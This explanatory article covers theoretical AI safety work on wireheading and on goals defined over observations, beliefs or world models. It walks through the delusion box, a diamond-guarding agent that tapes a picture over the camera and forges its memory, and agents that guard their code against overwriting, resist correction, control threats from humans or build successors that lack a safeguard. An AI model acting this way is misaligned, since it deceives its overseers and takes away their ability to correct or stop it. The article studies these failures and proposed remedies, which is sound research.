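# Goals defined over an agent's internal model instead of the world

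## Where a goal can be defined: observations, model variables and the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A chess program and a robot that plans how to move a cup are both agents. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or history. The agent tries to make this number as large as it can.

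The agent has no direct access to the world's state, so it has to compute that number from its sensor readings and whatever model of the world it has built from them. A designer who wants a result in the world therefore has to define the goal over some stand-in for that result, and the stand-in can fail to match it. The agent may then meet its goal without changing anything in the world, or even pursue something that does not exist.

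*Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, gives the example of a machine meant to put one apricot on a plate. The machine receives a video feed, and a person presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on the plate. As long as only a real apricot gets the button pressed, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver apricots. A more capable machine could instead make a fake apricot that fools the person, seize the button, or change the link between the button and its own input.

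Researchers call this sort of shortcut wireheading, in which the agent raises its reward signal by changing how the signal is produced instead of by doing the task. Some authors use the word only for narrower cases. The name goes back to the rats in Olds and Milner (1954), which pressed a bar to send current through a wire into their own brains.

### The agent loop

In the standard picture, an agent and its environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment moves into a new state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which is the data from its sensors. The history $h_t = a_1 o_1 \dots a_t o_t$ is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. For example, a camera image of a room is an observation, while the state includes the positions of all objects in the room, even those hidden behind the sofa.

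An observation leaves out most of the state, so a capable agent needs a world model, an internal account of how its surroundings work that it uses to predict and plan. Much of a world model concerns latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers from observations and never observes directly. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen and, because he hears nothing, believes they are resting. Their happiness, which is one of his motives, is a latent variable, and the silence is evidence about it. The thing in the world, if any, that a model variable stands for is called its referent, so the dogs themselves are the referent of the model's dog variables.

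At each step the agent also holds a belief state $b_t$, its current summary of what it has observed and done. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples of what a belief state can be: a list of probabilities over hidden states, or the internal numbers of a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. In either case the summary has to predict as well as the full record would. If $\pi$ is the agent's plan and $m$ the last step, then

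$$P(o_{t+1:m} \mid h_t, \pi) = P(o_{t+1:m} \mid b_t, \pi).$$

A belief state therefore never contains more information than the history behind it. If the history contains no information about whether the dogs are content, the belief state contains none either.

### Four inputs for a utility function

Suppose the agent has history $h$ and is considering a plan $\pi$ that ends at time $T$. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}$ be the expectation under the agent's current world model. The utility function $u$ can take any of four inputs.

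It can take the observations that the agent will receive:

$$V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\left[u(o_{1:T}) \mid h, \pi\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect a numerical reward, is a special case. The reward is part of the observation, and the utility equals the reward.

It can take the agent's own later beliefs:

$$V_{\text{belief}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\left[u(b_T) \mid h, \pi\right]$$

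It can take the future state of the world, as the present model predicts it:

$$V_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \sum_s P_{\text{now}}(s_T = s \mid h, \pi)\, u(s)$$

Or it can take the actual state of the world, weighted by the chances that really hold:

$$V_{\text{world}}(\pi) = \sum_s P_{\text{true}}(s_T = s \mid h, \pi)\, u(s)$$

The designer cares about $V_{\text{world}}$, but no agent can compute it, because no agent has $P_{\text{true}}$. An agent can calculate the other three. All three average over the same present model, and they differ only in whether the term inside the brackets depends on what the sensors will deliver, what the agent will believe, or what the world will be like.

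The robot planner described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) comes close to the present-model goal. It uses a video model to steer a robot arm towards a goal that the user supplies as a picture. An encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal picture into arrays of numbers. The planner then samples many action sequences, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and keeps the one whose predicted end point is nearest to the encoded goal. The robot carries out only the first action of that sequence, then plans again from a new frame. The planner therefore minimises a distance between two internal representations, one of them predicted, and the arm and the objects on the table affect that distance only through the encoder.

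The closest existing taxonomy, in the Alignment Forum essay *Agents over Cartesian World Models*, divides goals slightly differently. It sorts utility functions by whether they take actions, observations, environment states, the agent's internal states or some combination of these as input. Its paperclip maximiser has the utility function "number of paperclips in $e$", where $e$ is the environment state. But that agent also reasons from a model and maximises an *expected* number of paperclips, so the scheme gives $V_{\text{model}}$ and $V_{\text{world}}$ the same type. This is harmless if the agent's model is perfect, but otherwise much of the trouble comes from the difference between the two.

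### Guard or tamper

In a simple example, an agent has to keep a diamond safe overnight, and one camera points at the diamond's pedestal. If the agent stands guard, the diamond is still there in the morning with probability 0.8, and the camera shows whatever is there. The agent can instead spend the night fixing a picture of a diamond in front of the lens. The diamond is then still there with probability 0.3, but the camera shows a diamond either way. This second plan is sensor tampering, which means changing a measurement so that it indicates a good result whether or not the result occurred. The example assumes that the agent's model has all these numbers right.

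An observation goal assigns a score of 1 if the morning image contains a diamond and 0 otherwise. Guarding scores 0.8 and tampering scores 1.0, so the agent tampers. This is the correct choice under the goal, which depends only on the image, even though the agent's model correctly predicts that the diamond will probably be gone.

A present-model goal assigns a score of 1 to states in which the diamond is safe. Guarding has an expected score of 0.8. Tampering has an expected score of 0.3, since the picture over the lens adds nothing, so the agent stands guard.

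Under the later-belief goal, the payoff is the probability the agent will assign in the morning to the diamond being safe. If the agent guards overnight, the image shows whether the diamond is safe, so its belief will be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.8. If it tampers and remembers doing so, it learns nothing from the image, which would show a diamond either way, and its belief stays at 0.3. The agent therefore guards, as the present-model agent does.

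This agreement follows from a general fact about probability. If an agent keeps its memory and updates by the usual rules, the average of its later probabilities equals its present one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\left[P_T(\text{safe}) \mid \pi\right] = P_{\text{now}}(\text{safe} \mid \pi)$$

Such an agent cannot make a plan that leaves it, on average, more confident than the plan warrants. But the equation holds only under two conditions, and either can fail.

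One condition is memory. If the tampering plan also replaces the agent's record of the night with a false one of standing guard, the agent will trust the camera's image of a diamond in the morning, and its belief that the diamond is there will go to 1. When the agent compares the plans in advance, it scores this one 1.0 and guarding 0.8, so it chooses to tamper and erase the record.

| What the goal is a function of | Guard | Tamper and remember | Tamper and forget |
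|---|---|---|---|
| Observations received | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later beliefs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| State predicted by the present model | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Actual state | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The bottom two rows match only because the example gave the agent a correct model.

The example can include forgetting because a physical agent's memory is stored in its environment, where it can be altered. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that something had altered its memory. Sometimes it could, because a record containing an action that the agent's policy would never have chosen must be false. But they also construct an environment whose alterations the agent can't detect. The environment lets the record grow for a while, cuts off part of the new stretch, changes the last remaining observation, and starts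 again. Every action left in the record is one that the agent would have taken, so the record always looks genuine even as the number of alterations keeps growing. The tampering plan requires only that the agent can cause this kind of alteration, which the environment makes on its own in Orseau and Ring's construction.

The other condition is that the score be the probability itself. Suppose the designer had instead given a score of 1 for any belief above 0.25. If the agent tampered but kept its memory intact, its belief would be 0.3 whatever happened, so it would score 1.0. Guarding would still score 0.8, so the agent would tamper without deceiving itself.

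### Every goal is computed from something internal

An obvious objection to preferring the present-model goal is that the 0.8 it assigns to guarding is also just a number inside the agent. A commenter in *The Danger of Wishful Thinking*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that the agent knows only through its model that the world has the properties it wants, so an agent that alters its model alters what it perceives of the world. On that view, all three computable goals are about the inside of the agent rather than the diamond.

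Every goal that an agent acts on is computed from something internal, but goals still differ in whether the agent judges a plan by what it now expects to happen or by what it will later see or believe. When the present-model agent considers the tampering plan, it can predict that its later self would be certain the diamond is safe. But it scores the plan using its present model, which gives the diamond a 0.3 chance of being safe, so the later certainty does not affect the score.

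People also use their present motives to judge choices that would change those motives. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of methamphetamine. Hibbard uses a model of the world to predict that addiction would replace Hibbard's motives with ones that give no weight to health or family. Taking the drug might look fine by those later motives, but Hibbard declines because he judges the choice by his present ones.

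The same fork appears when an agent can rewrite its own utility function, and there it has a theorem on each side. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare two ways of scoring a future in which the utility function may change from step to step. Write $u_k$ for the function in force at step $k$ and $\gamma$ for a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later utility count for less. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the function it will have by then, and a "realistic" agent uses the function it has now:

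$$V_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \qquad V_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess agent that types its moves into a text interface and finds a bug through which it can replace its own utility function with the constant 1. This change is optimal for the hedonistic agent, because every later step then scores the maximum and the total comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value possible. The realistic agent also considers how the change would affect its later moves. A future self that scored the maximum for any move would win fewer games, which is worse by the agent's current utility function, so the agent leaves the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever modifications such an agent makes, it keeps choosing actions that are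 optimal by its original function. But if that function was wrong, the agent has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it.

They point out in a footnote that their result does not stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Their utility function takes actions and sensory inputs, so a false input can satisfy it even when the agent judges by its present function. Likewise, the diamond agent with the observation goal never changes its utility function and always judges by the present one, but it still covers the lens. A designer therefore has to choose separately which version of the utility function the agent judges by and what that function takes as input.

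### How a goal loses touch with the world

The simplest failure is that something alters the observations. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a judge that looks at the state and issues a reward $\check{r}$. The agent receives $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ is the distortion introduced by the current state $s$. In a state without distortion, $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. An agent that maximises $r$ has a reason to look for states in which $d_s$ returns a high number whatever the judge issued. The delusion box, from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalises this to any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Everitt and colleagues give a more everyday example, a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination,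 and stops driving.

Defining the goal over beliefs instead of observations removes some of that incentive but introduces other problems. Something may alter the beliefs, as the forged memory did, or the utility function may misinterpret accurate beliefs. A neural network's belief state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and the utility function has to compute from them whether the diamond is safe. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to score well, without being deluded, by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

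Model-based utility functions compute utility from variables in a learned world model instead of from raw observations. Errors in the model therefore become errors in the utility, as Hibbard states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Hibbard gives the example of an agent that models a pistol on a table as a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. The remedy is to keep improving the model, but a new model may come with a new ontology, a different set of objects and properties for describing the world. A goal written in the old terms may then refer to nothing in the new model, or to the wrong thing. Hibbard also notes that an agent might work out that it would better achieve its current goal if the model updates stopped, and act to stop them.

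Finally, the variable may have no referent. A model can contain a quantity that helps it make predictions but corresponds to nothing outside the model, and a goal defined over that quantity isn't about anything in the world. This possibility is part of what John Wentworth calls *The Pointers Problem*, which is how to say what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the latent variables a goal is defined over. Robot planners of the *V-JEPA 2* type face a crude version of it during training. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) explains that a model that learns only to predict its own representations can succeed trivially by mapping every observation to the same representation. For a planner built on such a model, every imagined future would match the goal picture, so every plan, including doing nothing, would score perfectly.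 The paper proposes tying the representations to measured physical states during training.

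## The delusion box: an agent that can rewrite what it observes

A goal defined over observations is the easiest kind to cheat. According to the wiki article *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an optimal reward-seeking agent would find ways to control its own reward channel. Later, in 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out what four idealised agents with different goals would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They argued that three of the four would do so, including one that does not seek reward and only tries to predict what it will see next.

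### The universal agent

All four are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, so no computer can run it. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. That guarantee lets them study what a goal leads to without worrying about whether the agent is clever enough to pursue it.

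A designer specifies such an agent by choosing a prior, a utility function and a horizon. The prior $\rho$ gives every computable environment a starting weight. In AIXI, a program $q$ of length $|q|$ bits gets weight $2^{-|q|}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight. As the history $h$ grows, the agent discards every program whose output doesn't match it, and $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that remain. The utility function $u$ takes the whole history as input. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much utility at a later step $k$ counts when the agent decides at step $t$.

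The agent values an action by averaging over the observations that might follow, on the assumption that it will choose well from then on:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao) \qquad v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

Here $|h|$ is the number of steps in the history. AIXI is the special case in which the utility is a reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, but AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment.

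### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent. The inner environment sends out a true observation $o^e_t$. The box applies a function $d_t$ to it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes this function itself. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have these two parts, so it has to discover the box by exploring.

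The four agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the observation, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed distance $m$ ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet the goal, which can happen once; otherwise 0 | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
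| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed distance $m$ ahead, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which rises as the history rules out more environments | Only the step exactly $m$ ahead |

### Agents that seek reward or a goal

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace every incoming reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on $P(\text{DB})$, the probability it assigns to the box existing, and on $\bar r$, the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't alter its rewards.

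Ring and Orseau compare a low estimate of the value of cheating with a high estimate of the value of honesty. Per step, using the box is worth at least $P(\text{DB}) \cdot 1$, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Honest work is worth at most $P(\text{DB})\,\bar r + (1-P(\text{DB}))\cdot 1$, which generously assumes that a world without a box pays full reward. The agent will use the box at the latest when the low estimate overtakes the high one:

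$$P(\text{DB}) > 1 - P(\text{DB})(1-\bar r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(\text{DB}) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67, if honest work yields 0.5 on average, and rises to $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, if it yields 0.9. An agent that is already doing well has less to gain from the box, so it needs to be surer that the box is there.

In practice the agent may switch much earlier, because the two estimates are so heavily biased towards honesty. Suppose it looks 100 steps ahead, honest work yields a reward of $\bar r$ per step whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt loses one step's reward before the agent goes back to work. The expected reward is then $100\,P(\text{DB}) + 99\,(1-P(\text{DB}))\,\bar r$ for trying the box and $100\,\bar r$ for not trying. With $\bar r = 0.9$, the agent tries the box if $P(\text{DB})$ exceeds about 8%. With $\bar r = 0.5$,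 the threshold is about 1%.

The threshold also depends on the cap on reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents, includes a gridworld with one tile that lets the agent overwrite its reward signal with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, roughly $10^{16}$. This is far more than the agent could earn by the rules, so even a tiny chance of finding such a tile would make it worth going out of its way to look.

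The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but its goal is still a function of its observations. It can have the box play back the shortest string of observations that meets the goal. If that string takes $n_{\text{fake}}$ steps and the honest route takes $n_{\text{honest}}$ actions, the halving for delay makes the fake worth at least $P(\text{DB}) \cdot 2^{-n_{\text{fake}}}$ and the honest route at most $2^{-n_{\text{honest}}}$. The agent therefore cheats no later than when

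$$P(\text{DB}) > 2^{\,n_{\text{fake}} - n_{\text{honest}}}$$

Suppose a robot's goal is to see a finished brick wall from three sides. Faking the three views takes 3 steps, while building the wall and walking round it takes 10. The threshold is $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128, so the robot fakes the views even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is slightly under 1%. If faking took as long as building, the threshold would be 1 and the argument would no longer show that the robot cheats.

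When the reward-seeking agent cheats, it alters only the reward part of its observation and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, so it cannot see the inner environment while it is receiving the fake ones.

### Agents that seek prediction or knowledge

A prediction-seeking agent seems harder to corrupt, since good prediction usually requires learning about the world. But it can also make the world easier to predict.

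The agent's predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it settles on the true environment $q$, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the shortest program for the true world is 1,000 bits long, that is about 1,000 mistakes. The environments that contain a delusion box together have far more weight than any single one of them. If their combined weight is 1/16, the agent needs only about four mistakes to become convinced that it has some kind of box, although it may know almost nothing else. Once these environments hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something trivial, such as an endless row of zeros. It then predicts perfectly, whereas it could still have mispredicted true observations.

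The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It scores by making $\rho(h)$ small, so it seeks observations that rule out as many environments as possible. Imagine eight equally likely worlds. Four contain a box, and those four differ only in what lies behind a certain door. If the agent has the box show it a fixed picture, it rules out the four worlds without a box. But the other four would all produce the same picture, so $\rho(h)$ stays at 1/2. If the agent leaves the box alone and looks behind the door, $\rho(h)$ can fall to 1/8.

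More generally, faked observations cannot reduce $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all the environments with a box, while true observations reduce it towards the weight of the single true environment. The agent may still try the box to learn whether it exists. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently.

### What the arguments rest on

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and acknowledge that these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The results depend most on an assumption in a footnote, that the agent has already explored and its $P(\text{DB})$ is "as high as needed". The threshold formulas show what the agent does once it believes in the box, but not that it will come to believe in it. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent also concerns an idealised version that knows the true environment when it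 plans, but still scores itself by $\rho(h)$. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly in the long run.

That expectation can't be relied on for universal agents in general. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that AIXI explores only as far as its prior makes exploring look worthwhile, and may stop too early. They cite Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's 2015 result that such an agent might never come to act optimally in its true environment if it believes the downsides of exploring are too great. An agent with an unlucky prior might therefore never find the box. This gap in the argument isn't reassuring, because the same prior could also keep the agent from learning the task it was built for.

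The framework has held up better. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. They say that Orseau's earlier general setting hinted at this class of functions but did not develop it rigorously. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if an agent gets a single payment of $1 - 1/t$ for pressing a button at step $t$ and doesn't discount the future, it can always do better by pressing the button one step later.

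In the idealised model, the designer could solve this problem by giving zero utility to any history in which the agent reprogrammed the box. This would work because a history includes the agent's actions, and the program for the box is a separate, labelled part of each action. A robot's actions, however, are motor commands, and none is labelled as tampering with a sensor. The designer would have to know in advance which sequences of movements end with a picture taped over the lens. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of prediction as typically very hard to get right.

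Training an agent with honest rewards doesn't rule out this problem either. When a person sends a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent must infer what that something is. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and that no observation can refute this. Both interpretations fit the data equally well as long as nobody interferes with the signal. The agent then has a reason to interfere, even if it started with no concept of a delusion box. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines a related question about language models that grade their own work.

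### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agents could delude themselves without risk, because nothing could happen to them in the meantime. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau remove this protection by placing the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is stored inside. The agent can also propose its own next version as part of each action. An agent whose code has changed may no longer pursue its old utility function, and in this sense it can die.

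For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case of the reward-seeking agent, in which its code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The agent still receives the true observations alongside its faked reward, so it can still detect danger while cheating.

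In this case the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves like the optimal survival agent. While its code is intact, it can set its reward to 1 at every step, and once it has become the simpleton, it gets 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is unchanged, which is the survival agent's utility function. Over 100 steps, an agent that survives throughout collects 100, and one whose code the environment overwrites after step 40 collects 40. The work the reward was meant to encourage affects the total only if it affects the agent's safety.

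The box also changes how the agent treats risk. An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step without altering its observations might accept a small danger to do a task that gives 0.9. Once it uses the box to give itself the maximum reward, it has no reason to take such a risk, because its reward can't go any higher.

This equivalence holds for the optimal agent in a two-program world, and Ring and Orseau extend it by analogy to learning agents and realistic settings. Seeking survival can also make an agent less curious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. After some experience of this, a survival agent never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

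The other agents fit the pattern less closely. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before it starts faking its observations, and Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating with the environment as ways to find one. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it has to watch the world to stay alive, but any true observation it lets in may be one it fails to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to protect its code, since an overwritten agent stops choosing informative actions. But staying intact has no value to it unless it also learns, so its behaviour does not reduce to survival.

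*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports a related result that does not rely on the two-program world. The result, from a 2022 paper, is that any behaviour that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent's physical integrity, including threats from humans. Here too the agent has no separate wish to live, but being shut down or repaired would interrupt the reward.

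The survival result depends on the range of the rewards, because Ring and Orseau let them run from 0 to 1 and give a dead agent 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, which treats death as a state that gives zero reward forever and finds that agents with only negative rewards become suicidal. If rewards run from −2 to −1, the delusion box can give at most −1 per step, while death gives 0, so the agent has a reason to let the environment overwrite its code. Adding the same constant to every reward would make no difference to an agent that couldn't die, but here it determines whether the agent guards its code.

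The result also does not apply directly to AIXI as Hutter defined it, because AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not expect the game to alter the player. Such an agent could learn to use a delusion box, but it cannot represent its own death as a change to its code.

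Putting AIXI fully inside its world is difficult. AIXI is not computable even in the weak sense that its candidate environments are, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, it does not consider any world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant that predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence. They prove that for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back to it. These sequences are a worst case, and the agent might never produce one. Ring and Orseau avoid these problems by running the agent's code on a device outside the environment, which keeps one part of the agent out of the world's reach.

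### Knowledge as the goal

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Orseau gives such agents some formal support in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proving that they explore their world optimally in the long run for a certain class of horizon functions. AIXI lacks this kind of guarantee.

But the agent in the delusion-box paper can fail in a random world. It is designed for environments that are deterministic programs, where it learns something about the world from every surprise. In a random world, a screen of static would surprise it forever, even though it has nothing to learn from the static. In one gridworld demonstration, two agents that sought unpredictable observations found a tile that produced random ones, got stuck on it and stopped exploring. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking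 Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that does not count noise as information. They also showed that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

A bigger problem is that few people want an AI system whose only aim is to find things out. Hibbard objected that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility and discount functions. He wanted a remedy that would suit many different goals, so he proposed computing utility from a learned model of the world. Curiosity also isn't necessarily harmless. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that a drive to reduce uncertainty can lead an agent to seek power, since an agent with more control has more ways to find out what it doesn't know. Such an agent could take over a laboratory to run its experiments, even if it never fools itself. The paper analyses a self-predicting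 version of AIXI, not the knowledge-seeking agents discussed above, and reports no experiments, so its argument is only a reason for caution about the 2011 conclusion.

### Learning the goal from observations

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), published in the same conference proceedings as the delusion-box paper, reaches a similar conclusion about reward more briefly. Dewey argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is a function of what the agent observes and does not match what people want from the agent. Dewey instead proposes a value learner, which does not know its true utility function at the start and treats its observations, including reward, as evidence about that function.

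This helps less than one might expect, because an agent that can fake its reward can also fake the evidence. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that considers two possible utility functions. Under $u_1$, the true one, with probability 2/3, losing is worth −1. Under $u_2$, with probability 1/3, losing is worth 1. A neutral outcome is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to always read 1. Only $u_2$ gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would then be certain that $u_2$ is right and that it has done as well as possible. It scores this plan at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that this simple kind of value learner assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward-seeker would.

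Their repair is a constraint on actions. The agent may take an action only if the rewards it predicts receiving match the rewards that its beliefs about the utility function imply. When the chess agent plans to lose with a rigged sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs give that reward only a 1/3 chance, so the constraint rules the plan out. Each action that remains is then worth

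$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the present probability of utility function $u$. The received reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing is now worth $-2/3 + 1/3 = -1/3$, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four reward-sensor settings. The reward-seeker always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. In most versions of the experiment, the constraint limited the value learner to the states in which the sensor worked properly.

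The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also requires the designer to supply beliefs about utility that agree with the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor is working. How to do this reliably is an open question. If one of the candidate utility functions measures utility by the reward received, the agent may still favor a rigged sensor. Some tampering also passes the test. In the chess example, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 leaves the probabilities in balance, although the agent gains nothing by installing it.

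### Making the agent wary of new schemes

Another approach keeps reward as the goal but restricts what the agent will do to get it, often by penalising it for diverging too far, statistically, from a trusted policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* finds that this is fragile when the trusted policy is itself a learned imitation. The designer has to allow only a small divergence to keep the agent from reaching near-maximal reward, which might involve taking over its reward channel. This limit can rise only extremely slowly as the imitator gets more training data.

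Ebtekar and Cohen instead change what the agent thinks it could lose. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of the same as long as it stays in familiar territory. It assigns an unfamiliar action some probability $p$ of yielding $-L$ from then on, so the action's value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. Whenever the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over. With $L = 999$, a $p$ of 0.2% is enough to trigger this. The delusion-box threshold also rose when honest work earned more reward, because the agent had less to gain from the box. Here the large possible loss makes the unfamiliar action even less attractive.

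They prove that the optimising part of the agent will never be the first to bring about any event $E$ that a short enough program could recognise from the history, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length of that program in bits and $C$ is a constant. Reprogramming a sensor could be such an event. The designer doesn't have to write the recognising program, which only has to exist and be short, and this is a large advantage over listing every forbidden sequence of actions. But each extra bit in the program doubles the $L$ required, and the guarantee lapses if a mentor ever tampers with the sensor.

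Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable. It also treats harmless and dangerous novelty alike, so it may miss good strategies that no mentor has tried. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent could also evade the safeguard by building a successor that lacks it. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

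## Language models rewarded by their own grades

No computer can run the agents in the delusion-box argument, but it is easy to build a learner in the same situation, one that supplies its own reward. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, come close to this whenever developers have them judge their own output and train them on the judgments. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers, and developers use the criticism to make new training data. David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting tested an extreme case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They had small language models grade their own answers and, in one version of the experiment, used the grade as the reward.

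### Why tampering is optimal

Africa and Ting start with a lemma about an agent whose reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, depends on what it observes. The agent's task actions affect its observations only by changing the state of the world, but one further action, $a_w$, acts on the observations directly. Africa and Ting assume that $a_w$ is always available and yields an expected reward of 1 in every state, while no task action yields more than $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, where $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.

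The proof compares two totals. With discount factor $\gamma$, an agent that takes $a_w$ at every step collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same maximum that the hedonistic chess agent reached by setting its utility function to 1. An agent that takes one task action first and then does as well as it can collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

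So the optimal policy takes $a_w$ every time. If honest work earns a reward of 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, tampering is worth 10 and starting with honest work is worth at most 9.9.

The discount factor cancels out, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward will tamper. Making agents short-sighted can't prevent tampering that takes a single step. This common proposal assumes that seizing control of a reward channel takes time.

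The lemma is simpler than Ring and Orseau's argument because it assumes more. Their agent had to find the delusion box and come to believe in it, whereas the lemma's agent has a tampering action that never fails. The lemma describes only the optimal policy, which training may not find.

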